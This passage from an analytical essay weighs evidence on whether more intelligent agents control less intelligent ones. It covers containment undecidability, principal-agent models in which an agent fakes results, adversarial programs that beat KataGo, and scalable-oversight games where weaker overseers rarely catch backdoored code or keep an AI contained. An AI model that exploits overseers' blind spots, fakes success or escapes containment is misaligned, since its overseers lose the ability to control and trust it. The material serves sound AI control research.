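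The students were more intelligent than the programs, which consist of a few probabilities, but they still earned less than the extortionate ones. Those programs could limit what each student earned relative to them, but they didn't reliably control the students, because most of the students didn't fully cooperate.

Later experiments suggest that extortion works better when the extortioner has an advantage outside the game. In *Extortion strategies resist disciplining when higher competitiveness is rewarded with extra gain*, extortionate players earned less than generous ones until the experimenters added a €10 bonus for coming out ahead. *Asymmetric Power Boosts Extortion in an Economic Experiment* describes a game in which some players could have a partner replaced. Those who used extortion averaged 27.1 cents and their partners 16.1 cents, while those who didn't use it averaged 22.1 cents.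 The extortioners' advantage came from their position rather than their ability, so a test of the gap version would have to hold that advantage fixed.

*Human players manage to extort more than the mutual cooperation payoff* (D'Arcangelo, Andreozzi and Faillo, 2021) found that people do try to extort one another. They succeeded only in games where extortion can be part of a Nash equilibrium, in which neither player could do better by changing strategy alone. In other games, their attempts led to a breakdown of cooperation.

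### Number of internal states

Another measure of a player's capacity is its number of internal states. A finite automaton is a machine with a fixed number of states. Its current state determines its move, and that state and the opponent's move together determine its next state. For example, a player that starts by cooperating and then copies its opponent's last move needs only two states, one for cooperating and one for defecting.

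In 1993 the economist Elchanan Ben-Porath studied repeated zero-sum games in which each player chooses an automaton, possibly at random, before the game starts, and one player's automaton can have more states than the other's. He proved that, as the automata get larger, the player with more states gains almost nothing from the extra states unless its number of states grows exponentially with its opponent's.

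Matching pennies shows why so many states are necessary. Two players each show heads or tails, and one of them wins if the coins match. Suppose the other player has an automaton with ten states, which is enough to repeat any cycle of ten moves. There are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 such cycles, and she picks one at random. Her opponent could watch the first ten moves and predict the rest, but his automaton would need a different state for each cycle she might have picked, so at least 1,024. If her automaton had 100 states, he would need more than 10³⁰. With far fewer states, he could win little more than half the time.

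The theorem therefore shows that the weaker player is well protected, but only while her choice stays secret. An opponent who knew her cycle of ten moves in advance could win every round with only ten states of his own, so his advantage would come from what he knew rather than from a larger automaton.

The necessary gap looks larger or smaller depending on the scale. A memory of *n* bits can be in 2ⁿ states, so 100 states need seven bits and 10³⁰ states need about 100 bits. The stronger player has about 10²⁸ times as many states as the weaker one but only about 14 times as many bits. Even an enormous advantage may make almost no difference if we measure intelligence in states, while a modest one may be enough if we measure it in bits. This is the problem with testing the gap version on a scale with arbitrary intervals. The theorem is also about winning rather than control.

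### Complexity

Limited memory, like an automaton's, is not the only limit on prediction. In *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* (2006), Shane Legg, who later defined universal intelligence with Hutter, considered programs with unlimited time, memory and data. His proxy was complexity, again meaning the length of the shortest program. He proved that for every program that tries to predict sequences of zeros and ones, there is a sequence it always gets wrong, and that this sequence is at most slightly more complex than the program.

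Each digit of the sequence is the opposite of what the predictor guesses after seeing the earlier digits. For example, suppose a predictor first guesses 0 and after that always guesses that the last digit will repeat. The sequence is then 1, 0, 1, 0, and so on, which is easy to continue, but the predictor gets every digit wrong. A program that generates the sequence needs only a copy of the predictor and a few extra instructions for reversing its guesses, so the sequence's complexity is at most the predictor's plus a small constant.

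Adding randomness doesn't help the predictor much. If it guesses at random, the program can output whichever digit the predictor is less likely to guess. Legg showed that the predictor then does no better than a coin toss.

Legg proved that any predictor able to learn every sequence up to a certain complexity must be about that complex itself. By "learn", he means that it eventually stops making mistakes, though nobody may know when. He also proved that predictors of roughly the required complexity exist. A predictor of about 1,020 bits plus a fixed amount can learn every sequence with a complexity of up to 1,000 bits. But above some level of complexity, which he put at around 1,000 bits for reasonable choices, he showed that nobody can prove that a particular predictor has this ability.

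A simple overseer may still be able to predict a more complex subject well enough to control it. Legg showed that some very simple predictors can learn sequences far more complex than themselves. If a sequence begins with a million random binary digits and continues with zeros forever, a program that always guesses zero will make about half a million mistakes and then no more. Similarly, a manager may be able to predict when a brilliant assistant will arrive at work without being able to predict anything he will write there. Her control over him depends on whether she can predict the behaviour she cares about.

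Constructing the sequence that defeats a predictor also requires knowing exactly how the predictor works. To surprise his manager every time by this method, an assistant would have to know what she is going to guess. A more intelligent manager could still be surprised this way, because the theorem applies to every predictor, however complex.

Complexity isn't a good proxy for intelligence either. A long table of random digits is more complex than a short program that can learn, but it isn't more intelligent.

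### Computability

Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2021), in *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained*, used a related construction to argue that people can't guarantee that a superintelligent machine will be contained. They call a machine containable if some strategy would stop it from acting whenever it was going to harm people and let it act otherwise. Such a strategy requires a checker that can decide whether running any given program on any given input will cause harm.

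They show that no such checker can exist by relating it to the halting problem. In 1936 Turing proved that no program can correctly determine, for every program and input, whether the program will eventually finish or run forever. The argument has four steps:

1. Take any program and any input.
2. Write a new program that runs the first one harmlessly in isolation and then, if it finishes, does something harmful.
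3. The new program causes harm if and only if the original program finishes.
4. A checker that could always identify harmful programs could therefore solve the halting problem, which is impossible.

Alfonseca and colleagues apply this result to superintelligence by assuming that a superintelligent machine can run any program and that its input may be as complicated as the state of the world. They acknowledge that their conclusion concerns a single method that works in every case. People might still find approximate methods with a very small but nonzero error rate.

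*Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) in Cambridge, objects that engineers want to know what particular programs will do, not arbitrary ones. A program that only prints "I am not dangerous" and stops is easy to predict. Similarly, no method can prove or disprove every mathematical statement, but people have still proved Pythagoras' theorem. CSER adds that designers could build a very capable machine that doesn't run arbitrary programs. It accepts that complex software can still have unintended consequences, which is a practical problem that doesn't depend on the theorem.

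This objection seems right, and a small example supports it. A busy beaver is a simple abstract machine that writes as many symbols as possible for its size before it stops. In a 2016 version of *Superintelligence cannot be contained*, Alfonseca and colleagues noted that people believed about 40 machines with only five working states would run forever, but couldn't prove it. No general method can settle such questions for machines of every size. But in 2024 an online collaboration settled all the remaining five-state cases by studying the machines individually.

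The busy beavers also show that a program can be extremely hard to predict without being intelligent. The proof doesn't depend on a difference in intelligence. It applies to any machine that can run arbitrary programs, including an ordinary laptop if we ignore the limits of its memory. Alfonseca and colleagues quote Turing's remark that a disciplined man with paper, pencil and rubber is in effect a universal machine. According to Yuan (2021), Alfonseca thinks that full control of machines only as intelligent as people would also be impossible, and he asks whether anyone can control a human being in all circumstances.

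The intelligence of the checker doesn't matter either. If no program can be a perfect checker, then a superintelligent program can't be one, even for programs much less intelligent than itself. The theorem therefore doesn't support the gap version, because it rules out the same guarantee whichever agent is more intelligent. It doesn't support the threshold version either, because, like Yampolskiy's argument, it rules out a guarantee rather than control itself.

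Alfonseca and colleagues also rely on Rice's theorem. By this theorem, no general method can decide whether a program has a given property of a certain kind if some programs have it and others don't. In *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines*, Fox (2024) argues that the theorem doesn't in general apply to traits such as being contained or moral. Deciding whether an arbitrary machine has such a trait is therefore not necessarily impossible, although it may be for some traits.

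Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024), in *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, accept the impossibility for arbitrary programs but propose to avoid it through design. Engineers could start with components proved safe and combine them only in ways that preserve safety. If a system always answers in a limited number of steps, they could also add a filter that passes each answer to a second program, the judge, and replaces any answer the judge rejects with a harmless one.

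The judge doesn't have to be more intelligent than the system it judges. In a simple example from Melo and colleagues, a program estimates the probability that a picture shows a cat, and a filter keeps the estimate between 0 and 1. The filter can't recognise cats, but it always works, however good the program is at recognising them.

It's much harder to write a judge that can recognise every harmful answer, and Melo and colleagues regard this as the main practical difficulty. A building owner who can't tell good engineering from bad has the same problem. The guarantee can also fail when developers let a system act repeatedly, using the result of each step to choose the next, because such a system may never stop. Limiting the number of steps would ensure that it stops, but would make it less useful for long tasks.

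### Information and incentives

Economists study control mainly through principal-agent models, in which a principal, such as an employer, delegates a task to an agent, such as a worker. The two want different things, and the principal usually can't see everything the agent knows and does.

Suppose a shop owner hires a salesman to arrange a sale worth €2,000 to her. He has an 80% chance of success if he works hard and a 40% chance if he doesn't. Working hard is unpleasant enough that he would want €100 for it. If the owner could watch him, she could pay him €100 to work hard. But if she can see only whether he reports a sale, and can't fine him if he fails, she has to offer a bonus.

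Working hard raises his chance of a bonus by 40 percentage points, so the bonus must be at least €250 for him to choose to do it (0.4 × 250 = 100). He then earns €200 on average, which is €100 more than he would have accepted if she could watch him. Economists call this extra €100 an agency rent. The owner pays it to keep control when she can't see everything. She still gets the behaviour she wants, so the rent isn't a sign that she has lost control.

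A more intelligent salesman might cost her less or more. If he finds an easier way to do the same work, so that he needs only €60 to make up for the effort, the necessary bonus falls to €150 and the rent to €60. Suppose instead that he can fake some sales, which raises his chance of appearing to succeed without hard work from 40% to 60%. Working hard then improves his chance of a bonus by only 20 percentage points, so the bonus has to rise to €500 and the rent rises to €300.

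In *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?*, the economist Robin Hanson takes this literature as evidence against the fear that people will lose control of more capable AI systems. He was replying to the AI researcher Paul Christiano, who worries that such systems will gradually gain influence by pursuing goals that are easy to measure but differ from what people want. Economists have found many things that make delegation harder, including hidden actions, unreliable information about results, impatience, and agents who can coordinate with one another. But according to Hanson, they haven't found that smarter agents cause more trouble, all else equal. Standard models assume agents are perfectly rational, yet usually predict only modest rents. He also doubts that a child ruler would be worse off with more capable advisers.

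The serious weakness in this argument is that the standard models usually treat the principal as perfectly rational too. An employer who can work out everything a perfectly rational worker might do is no less intelligent than the worker in any way that matters to the model, so the modest rents can't show what happens as a gap in intelligence grows. An extensive search, which included asking several specialists in contract theory, found only two models in which the principal is less rational than the agent.

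The shop shows how much the assumption matters. Suppose the salesman can fake sales but the owner doesn't realise this. She offers the usual bonus of €250. If he works hard, he can expect €200 in bonuses, minus the €100 at which he values his effort, which leaves €100. If he relies on fakes instead, he can expect 0.6 × €250 = €150 for no effort, so he fakes. The owner then makes a real sale only 40% of the time, so on average she brings in €800 and pays out €150 in bonuses. She would have been better off offering no bonus, since he would have made just as many real sales.

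In one of the few published models of this kind, an employer doesn't know that a worker can improve short-term results in ways that harm the firm's future, and the worker benefits from doing so. Such models don't settle the dispute, because their conclusions follow almost directly from what they assume the principal doesn't know. Someone who shares Hanson's view could reply that real employers are often unaware of what their staff can do, and that economists would have modeled this unawareness more often if it explained many real failures. That is a reasonable point about ordinary firms, where differences in intelligence are fairly small, but it is little guide to cases where the differences are much larger.

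The models also usually assume that courts will enforce any contract, so an employer can hold a worker to an agreement even if he is cleverer than she is. If the worker could defeat the court as well, the standard results would no longer apply. Whether he could do so depends on his intelligence relative to everyone who helps the employer, including judges and the police, so comparing only the worker and the employer would not be enough.

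## Evidence from people whose ability was measured

A fair test of the control claim requires measuring intelligence without looking at who controls whom. One way is to use test scores from before anyone gained authority. Sweden has such scores for almost every man of a generation, because military service was compulsory and the armed forces tested men at about 18. Decades later, some of these men were running companies and towns.

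### Chief executives

*Are CEOs born leaders?* (Adams, Keloharju and Knüpfer, 2018) combined these scores with data on nearly all male chief executives of Swedish companies. It used scores for 1.27 million men born between 1951 and 1978, about 26,000 of whom ran a company at some point from 2004 to 2010.

The cognitive test covered reasoning, vocabulary, spatial ability and technical understanding. The army reported results on a scale from 1 to 9, on which 5 is average and each step is half a standard deviation, or about 7.5 IQ points. Psychologists also interviewed the men and rated their noncognitive ability, which includes persistence, emotional stability and willingness to take responsibility.

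Only 148 of the men ran a large company, meaning one with assets of more than 10 billion kronor (about $1.3 billion). The median chief executive in this group had a higher cognitive score than 83% of all the men. The other 17% come to about 215,000 men. Half of the 148 chief executives scored above their group's median, so about 74 of those 215,000 men, or roughly one in 3,000, ran a large company in those years.

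A lack of interest in business can't explain why so few of the high-scoring men ran large companies, though some may have preferred a quieter job. Adams and colleagues combined each man's cognitive score, noncognitive score and height, weighting each by how well it predicted who became a chief executive. More than 60,000 men had a better combination than the median head of a large company. About 18,000 of them were company managers, and some 3,600 of these managers ran smaller firms.

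Noncognitive ability got 58% of the weight, cognitive ability 31% and height 12%. By this reckoning, an extra centimetre of height improved a man's chances about as much as 0.9 IQ points. A low cognitive score was still a serious obstacle, since none of the 148 scored 3 or less, compared with about 20% of all the men.

The control claim is about pairs of agents, and we can calculate results for pairs from the distributions that Adams and colleagues published. A randomly chosen chief executive of a large company scores higher than a randomly chosen man in 74% of cases, scores lower in 14%, and ties in the rest. But a random man poorly represents the experts a large company employs. Adams and colleagues also give the scores of about 40,000 engineers. A random engineer scores higher than a random chief executive of a large company in 40% of cases, scores lower in 39%, and ties in 21%.

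| Chief executive of | Scores lower than a random man | Scores lower than a random engineer |
|---|---|---|
| A large company | 14% | 40% |
| A small company | 30% | 61% |
| A family firm, as the founder's heir | 34% | 66% |

These engineers don't necessarily work for the chief executives in the comparison, and a large company may attract better engineers than average. So the percentages are only estimates of what a researcher would find inside real firms.

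Errors in the test could explain the result for random men but not the one for engineers. Suppose every chief executive of a large company were more intelligent than every other man, and the test put one pair in five in the wrong order. The chief executive would then appear less intelligent in 20% of pairs, which matches the data for random men if we count half of the ties. Counting ties the same way in the data for engineers gives 50%. A test that ordered four pairs in five correctly couldn't produce that figure unless the engineer really was more intelligent in about half the pairs.

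### Politicians and their brothers

In *Who Becomes a Politician?* (2017), Dal Bó, Finan and colleagues used the same army test to study men who stood for office in Sweden between 1991 and 2010. The average man scored 5.1. Candidates who failed to win a seat on a municipal council averaged 5.6, councillors 6.0, mayors 6.4 and members of parliament 6.7. Parties also tended to put their highest scorers at the top of their candidate lists. In 96% of municipalities, the councillors scored higher on average than the men they represented.

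So more intelligent people are more likely to gain office, at least in Sweden, but they may still be less intelligent than the people who advise them. In 2011, members of parliament averaged 6.4, lawyers and judges 6.8, academic economists 7.0 and doctors 7.4. If scores in each group follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1.4, which is about what Adams and colleagues found among lawyers, a random economist outscores a random member of parliament about 62% of the time. LeCun therefore seems right that political leaders often have advisers smarter than themselves.

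Family background complicates the link between scores and office. Men whose fathers were in the top quarter of earners scored 0.45 standard deviations higher than men whose fathers were in the bottom quarter. Scores also correlated at 0.51 with years of schooling. Rich parents might help their sons both do well in the test and get into politics.

Dal Bó and colleagues therefore compared politicians with their siblings (for the army test, their brothers). The gap in cognitive scores between councillors and their brothers was 70% as large as the gap between councillors and the population, so most of the politicians' advantage can't come from richer or better-educated parents. Some of it may come from personality, because men with high cognitive scores also tended to do well in the army's interview (correlation 0.34).

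The fathers of Swedish councillors had earned about as much as other men of their age, but the fathers of chief executives had earned considerably more, especially if their sons ran large companies. Family wealth may therefore explain part of the link between test scores and running a company.

### What a weak correlation means for a pair

Most research on intelligence and leadership concerns smaller groups and less powerful people. *Intelligence and leadership* (Judge, Colbert and Ilies, 2004) combined 151 samples and estimated the correlation between the two at 0.21, or 0.27 after adjusting for the fact that intelligence often varies less in such samples than in the general population.

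If both intelligence and leadership follow a bell curve, a correlation of *r* means that the more intelligent of two randomly chosen people is also the better leader with probability

1/2 + arcsin(*r*)/π

where the arcsine is in radians. With *r* = 0.21 this comes to 57%, and with *r* = 0.27 it comes to 59%. The less intelligent person is therefore the better leader in more than 40% of pairs. If leadership were the same thing as control, the rarity version of the control claim would be clearly false among people.

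The correlation of *r* = 0.27 implies that the less intelligent person is the better leader in 42% of pairs 15 IQ points apart, 35% of pairs 30 points apart, and 28% of pairs 45 points apart. As the gap version predicts, this share falls as the gap grows, but slowly. These figures assume that leadership rises with intelligence at the same rate across the whole range.

Judge and colleagues found that the correlation was stronger when other people judged how intelligent someone was than when researchers used written tests. One likely reason is that people assume leaders are intelligent. If so, correlations based on these judgments make the control claim look better supported than it is.

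### Leaders who are too clever for their group

In 1985 the psychologist Dean Keith Simonton proposed that leaders can be too intelligent for the people they lead. In his theory, a leader can influence less intelligent people only if they can understand her, which he took to require an IQ no more than about 16 points below hers. More intelligent people may criticise her and compete with her. Her influence therefore depends on the share of the group that is less intelligent but can understand her, minus the share that is more intelligent.

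Suppose the group's average IQ is 100 and its standard deviation is 16.

| Leader's IQ | Less intelligent but able to follow her | More intelligent | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 34% | 50% | −16 |
| 108 | 38% | 31% | 7 |
| 119 | 31% | 12% | 19 |
| 140 | 6% | 1% | 5 |

The difference is largest at an IQ of about 119, or 1.2 standard deviations above the group's average. A leader with an IQ of 140 has almost no rivals, but hardly anyone understands her.

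*Can Super Smart Leaders Suffer From Too Much of a Good Thing?* (Antonakis, House and Simonton, 2017) tested this prediction on 379 middle managers, most of them from seven multinational companies. Each manager took a short intelligence test, and their superiors, subordinates and peers rated their leadership. The researchers estimated that the average IQ in the groups was about 106, so they expected managers with an IQ of about 124 to get the best ratings. Ratings peaked at about 120, which is close enough to be consistent with the theory.

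If influence works this way, a person who is far more intelligent than a group is less likely to lead it than someone who is moderately more intelligent. That counts against the takeover version, which says that the more intelligent agent ends up in control. But the theory assumes that very intelligent leaders can't simplify what they say without seeming condescending or unsophisticated. Antonakis and colleagues accept that if such leaders could, they would have no trouble being understood, and more intelligence would never reduce their influence. An agent that was much better than people at explaining things might well be able to simplify in this way.

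The study also measured how good a leader each manager seemed, not how much power they had. Adams and colleagues looked for signs that very high intelligence was a handicap among Swedish chief executives and found none, since pay kept rising with cognitive scores up to the top of the scale. Antonakis and colleagues cite work by Simonton in which the most brilliant American presidents performed better in office but had won their elections by the narrowest margins.

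### Holding office and being in control

To find out who is in control, a researcher has to look at what happens when two people disagree. None of these studies recorded that, and holding a high office or being rated a good leader is not the same as having control.

However, the data are evidence about control over a limited range of behaviour. Employees mostly work on what their company assigns them and would work on something else if the company's plans changed. If that is enough for control, and if the chief executive sets the plans, the less intelligent person is in control in a large share of pairs of chief executives and engineers. Someone defending the rarity version has to argue either that control over people's tasks doesn't count or that chief executives don't have it, since a board of directors can overrule or dismiss them. Both arguments are possible, but the defender should choose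 one before seeing the scores.

The gaps in these pairs are also small compared with those that worry people who write about superintelligence. The widest gaps we can infer from the Swedish data involve heads of small companies. About 2% of them, or some 460 men, scored 1 or 2 on the army test. An employee who scored 9 would be at least three standard deviations, or 45 IQ points, above them. Some of these men probably employ such a person, but nobody has looked for these pairs or checked who gets their way. If there were clear cases of the head controlling the employee, any threshold would have to lie above 45 points, at least for control over that kind of behaviour.

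Two adults whose scores differ by 45 points still speak the same language, live under the same laws and need about the same amount of sleep. We can't assume that a trend among such people continues for agents that differ much more.

### Rulers and heirs

Chief executives and politicians usually have to compete for their positions, which filters out most people with low scores. Inheritance is a weaker filter, so it should produce more cases in which the person in charge is much less able than the people who serve them.

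In a passage quoted in *And the AI would have got away with it too, if*, Robin Hanson argues that able agents aren't especially dangerous to their employers. He imagines a twelve-year-old monarch who needs people to manage a kingdom, and thinks it "far from obvious" that the child is worse off on average with a smarter adviser. He suspects the opposite, and also doubts that the child would be worst off with the smartest advisers possible.

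The post's reply is a list of child monarchs who lost their thrones. Edward V of England was 12 when his protector, the future Richard III, deposed him and then probably had him killed. Athitayawong, the ten-year-old king of Ayutthaya in what is now Thailand, reigned for 36 days before his chief administrator removed him. The list also includes the Guangxu Emperor of China, although he was 27 when the Empress Dowager Cixi put him under house arrest.

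These cases refute the idea that a ruler is always safe with able advisers, but Hanson's claim was about averages. One reader objected that the list includes only children who lost power, so it doesn't show how often this happened. The post mentions that advisers have deposed many adult rulers too, and the reader answered that the test is whether they deposed child rulers at a higher rate. Suppose advisers deposed 10 of 40 child rulers and 100 of 400 adult rulers. The rate would be 25% in both groups, although the gap in ability between ruler and adviser was much wider for the children. That would be evidence against the gap version. A 50% rate for children would be evidence for it.

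Even a careful count would leave two problems. Children differ from adult rulers in more than intelligence, since they have fewer allies, less experience and often a regent with the legal right to govern for them. Any of these differences might explain a higher rate of deposition among children. A child can also keep the throne without controlling anything, as when a regent makes every decision for ten years and then steps aside.

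The comparison also doesn't test Hanson's claim directly. A direct test would compare child rulers who had very able advisers with those who had mediocre ones, and the list doesn't show whether Richard III was more intelligent than the protectors who stayed loyal to other young kings. Another reader suggested that abler agents might widen the range of outcomes, so that a ruler with a brilliant adviser would usually do better but suffer a worse disaster when things went wrong. Hanson could then be right about the average ruler even if brilliant advisers caused the worst disasters.

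The post's main point is that economists mostly study agents who work under courts and contracts, and that these protections are often weaker in politics. Edward V, for example, could not sue his protector. On this view, able advisers stay loyal because they could be caught and punished, so Hanson's argument assumes that courts or rivals will restrain AI systems too.

Family firms are a form of inherited rule in which courts do protect the ruler, and some of these rulers have taken cognitive tests. Adams and colleagues identified 1,494 chief executives who belonged to a later generation of the family that owned the firm. These heirs averaged 5.73 on the test, compared with 6.15 for outsiders who ran family firms and 5.15 for all men. The heirs were therefore somewhat more able than average, but a random engineer outscores a random heir about two-thirds of the time. An heir who runs the firm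 can usually rely on his family's shares to keep him in the job, and a more intelligent employee can't take those shares by arguing better than he does.

The data on family firms also have a selection problem, but in the opposite direction from the list of child monarchs. They leave out heirs who had already lost the company or had never managed to take charge of it, whereas the list leaves out monarchs who kept their thrones. To find out how much an heir's ability matters, a researcher would have to start with everyone who stood to inherit a firm and record who was still making its decisions ten years later.

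## Evidence from rated players and AI systems

The widest gaps between Swedish army recruits are small compared with those in games, where a program on a phone can now beat the world chess champion. Games also have a scale that gives the size of a gap a definite meaning. Game results are only indirect evidence about control, because winning a game isn't the same as controlling the opponent. But they can show how much an advantage in skill can achieve and what it takes to cancel it.

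### What a rating difference predicts

Chess players use Elo ratings, which the physicist Arpad Elo devised. The ratings predict a player's average score per game, with one point for a win and half a point for a draw:

expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(*D*/400))

Here *D* is the opponent's rating minus the player's own. For a player rated 400 points below her opponent, *D*/400 is 1, so she should score 1/(1 + 10) = 1/11, or about 9%. At a gap of 200 points she should score 24%, and at 800 points 1/101, or about 1%. The predicted score never reaches zero, so if the formula held at every gap, the weaker player would always have some chance of winning.

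The formula gives rating differences a consistent meaning, as an interval scale should. A lead of 100 points predicts a score of 64% whether the players are beginners or grandmasters. The starting point is arbitrary, because adding 500 points to everyone's rating changes no prediction. For the same reason, ratings from two groups that never play each other can't be compared. The best player on a remote island might have a rating of 2,000 and still lose to an average club player from the mainland.

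Elo ratings assume that one number describes a player's strength against every opponent, so odds multiply. If Iris scores three points for every point Kofi scores against her, and Kofi does equally well against Lena, then Iris should score nine points for every one of Lena's, or 90% of the points. Real results sometimes contradict this prediction.

### When results run in circles

If three people play rock-paper-scissors and one always plays rock, one always paper and one always scissors, each beats one opponent and loses to the other. All three therefore get the same rating, and the formula predicts an even contest in every game, although every result is certain.

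Most tables of results mix a ranking with some circularity. The AI researcher David Balduzzi and his colleagues showed how to separate the two. Suppose Iris wins 75% of her games against Kofi and Kofi wins 75% of his against Lena, but Lena wins 60% of hers against Iris. Subtracting losses from wins gives leads of 50, 50 and 20 percentage points. Each player's average lead, counting zero for a game against oneself, can serve as a rating. Iris gets (50 − 20)/3 = 10, Kofi gets 0 and Lena gets −10.

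| Game | Actual lead | Lead the ratings predict | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iris against Kofi | 50 | 10 | 40 |
| Kofi against Lena | 50 | 10 | 40 |
| Lena against Iris | 20 | −20 | 40 |

The remainder is purely rock-paper-scissors, with each player beating the next by the same amount, and it is larger than the part that fits the ranking. Iris has the highest rating and Lena the lowest, yet Lena usually beats Iris.

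Someone who ranks agents by contests therefore needs to know how circular the results are. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) cites an argument by Wojciech Czarnecki and colleagues that games such as Go become less circular as players improve. If that is right, a program far better than any person should beat nearly all weaker players. But Wang and colleagues found an exception, in which a weaker program beat a superhuman one.

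### A weak program that beats a superhuman one

KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program at the time, learned by playing against itself. Wang and colleagues trained another program only on games against a fixed copy of KataGo, and let it check how KataGo would respond to any position. This training took less than 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo.

KataGo lost all 1,048 games against the new program when it chose its moves without searching ahead. It still lost 95.7% of games when it searched 4,096 positions before each move, which Wang and colleagues estimate makes it much stronger than the best human players, and 72% even when it searched ten million.

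The program that beats KataGo doesn't play good Go, and it loses to human amateurs. It wins by luring KataGo into leaving a large ring of stones open to capture, a danger that people easily see. Human experts have learned the trick and used it to beat several superhuman programs, without a computer's help.

Elo ratings would badly mispredict these games. If KataGo beat an amateur 99 times in 100, and the amateur beat the weak program 9 times in 10, Elo ratings would imply odds of 99 × 9 = 891 to 1 in KataGo's favour against the weak program.

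*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested three ways of removing the weakness. KataGo's developer had already added examples of the trick to its training, and the improved KataGo never lost to the original attacker. But some further training raised the attacker's win rate from 0% to 92%. The researchers next trained an attacker and a defender against each other for nine rounds. The final defender lost only a few percent of its games against earlier attackers, but a new attacker, trained with less than 5% of the computing power used for the defender, beat it 81% of the time. They also built a Go program with a different type of neural network, and the same kind of trick worked against it. More searching made the defenders harder to beat, but they could still be beaten.

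These results show that an agent can be better overall and still usually lose to one particular opponent, a case that seemed contrived earlier. They count against the assumption that the agent that is better at achieving goals in general will get its way in a given dispute. The opponent even gets KataGo to make the moves that the opponent needs, which comes close to control within the game.

The case is weaker evidence about the gap version, because other things were far from equal. The attacker could practise against a copy of KataGo any number of times, while KataGo couldn't learn from its defeats. Legg's proof that every predictor can be fooled also relies on knowing exactly how the predictor works. Either side of a relationship could have this advantage. Developers can test a fixed copy of an AI system thousands of times before releasing it, but a system that talks to millions of people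 can also learn a lot about how people respond.

### How much a head start is worth

Chess players sometimes even out a contest by removing one of the stronger player's pieces. A missing knight is a disadvantage in resources, so these games show how large such a disadvantage superior skill can overcome.

Leela Chess Zero is a chess program with special versions for playing without a particular piece. The project's *Fine tuning Lc0 network for odds games* (2024) describes an unofficial match in which Leela played without a knight against the grandmaster Aleksandr Lenderman. Leela won 14 games, drew two and lost two. With the same handicap, an earlier program, Komodo Dragon, had won only three of 21 games against grandmasters, drawn eight and lost ten.

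In *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela*, Kaufman reports three matches between Leela and Hikaru Nakamura, one of the world's best players at fast chess. Nakamura drew the match in which Leela played without a queen, at a very fast speed. At a slightly slower speed, he lost 14–2 when Leela played without a knight and 9.5–4.5 when it played without a rook.

| Leela's opponent | Piece missing | Leela's score | Equivalent lead in Elo points |
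|---|---|---|---|
| Lenderman | Knight | 15 out of 18 | 280 |
| Nakamura | Knight | 14 out of 16 | 338 |
| Nakamura | Rook | 9.5 out of 14 | 130 |
| Nakamura | Queen | Half the points | 0 |

The last column comes from running the Elo formula backwards. Against Nakamura, Leela performed about 208 points worse when it gave up a rook instead of a knight. The real difference is probably larger because, as Kaufman notes, Leela had better hardware for the later match. These estimates are rough because there were so few games.

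Time matters as well as material. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela vs GM Joel Benjamin* (2025) reports a match in which another grandmaster, Liang, had an extra knight. He drew four and lost six of the ten games played with three minutes per player and two extra seconds per move. In the other four games he won one and drew three. Joel Benjamin then played eight games at the slow speed of traditional tournaments, also with an extra knight. According to a post quoted in Blass's *GM Joel Benjamin vs Leela Knight Odds Classical match*, he led 4–3 before the last game. An extra knight was thus roughly enough for Benjamin to match Leela when he had time to think, although it wasn't enough for Nakamura in fast chess.

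The developers have since tried larger handicaps. In November 2025, 19 strong players in Jerusalem played Leela at the slow speed, usually with an extra rook. According to Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025), people had for decades thought it obvious that a master would win with that advantage. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026) describes a prize for strong players who beat a version that gives up its queen for a knight, and announces a challenge in which Leela starts without either knight.

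This evidence fits the gap version, with winning in place of control. As programs have improved, people have needed a larger material advantage to compete with them. A fixed advantage, such as a legal right or a locked door, could likewise work against one opponent but fail against a cleverer one.

Chess doesn't fit the threshold version, though, because some head starts are decisive at any gap in skill. A player with a king and a queen against a lone king can force checkmate against even the best player imaginable, using a standard method that club players learn. A defender of the threshold version can reply that this depends on the rules. A chess player may not bribe the arbiter or hide the queen, but outside chess a clever agent can look for actions nobody thought to forbid. That is a good reason not to assume that an employer or a government has an equally decisive advantage, though it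 doesn't show that nobody has ever had one.

### Overseers weaker than the systems they check

Skill at chess is a poor proxy for intelligence, so a better test would measure general ability separately from success in the contest. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) did this with language models in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*. They measured general ability using ratings from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two models' answers and vote for the one they prefer. To measure ability at a task, they had the models play against one another and fitted Elo ratings to the results.

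Engels and colleagues propose that a line flat at both ends connects the two ratings. Below some level of general ability, a model can't play the game at all, so small improvements make no difference. Above that level, its task rating rises in a straight line. At a still higher level it plays perfectly, and further intelligence is no help. In symbols, where *g* is general ability and *E* is the task rating:

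- *E* = *E*₁ if *g* is at most *g*₁
- *E* = *E*₁ + *α*(*g* − *g*₁) if *g* is between *g*₁ and *g*₂
- *E* = *E*₂ if *g* is at least *g*₂

The slope *α* is the number of task points gained for each extra point of general ability. For example, suppose the line starts to rise at a general rating of 1,100, gains two task points for each general point, and levels off at 1,300. Models with general ratings of 1,150 and 1,250, which differ by 100 general points, are then 200 task points apart, and the weaker one should score 24%. Models at 1,350 and 1,450 are also 100 general points apart, but they have the same task rating, so each should score 50%.

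Engels and colleagues tested the idea on a simple game. Two players take turns adding 1, 2, 3 or 4 to a count, and whoever reaches 21 wins. The first player can guarantee a win by starting with 1 and then always adding 5 minus the number her opponent just added, which takes the count to 6, 11, 16 and finally 21. A child who knows this strategy and goes first will beat any opponent, however intelligent.

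The models wrote programs to play the game, and the results roughly followed the predicted line, levelling off once models had found the winning strategy. Some weaker models didn't fit the line well. Engels and colleagues suggest that Chatbot Arena ratings may partly reflect what people like in an answer rather than intelligence.

They then studied four games in which an overseer tries to stop or detect an opponent, and estimated how often oversight would succeed if the opponent's general rating were 400 points above the overseer's.

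| Game | What the overseer has to do | Estimated success |
|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Identify the hidden opponent in a group | 13.5% |
| Debate | Decide which of two debaters is right | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | Decide whether a program has a hidden flaw | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Keep an AI contained in a simulated story | 9.4% |

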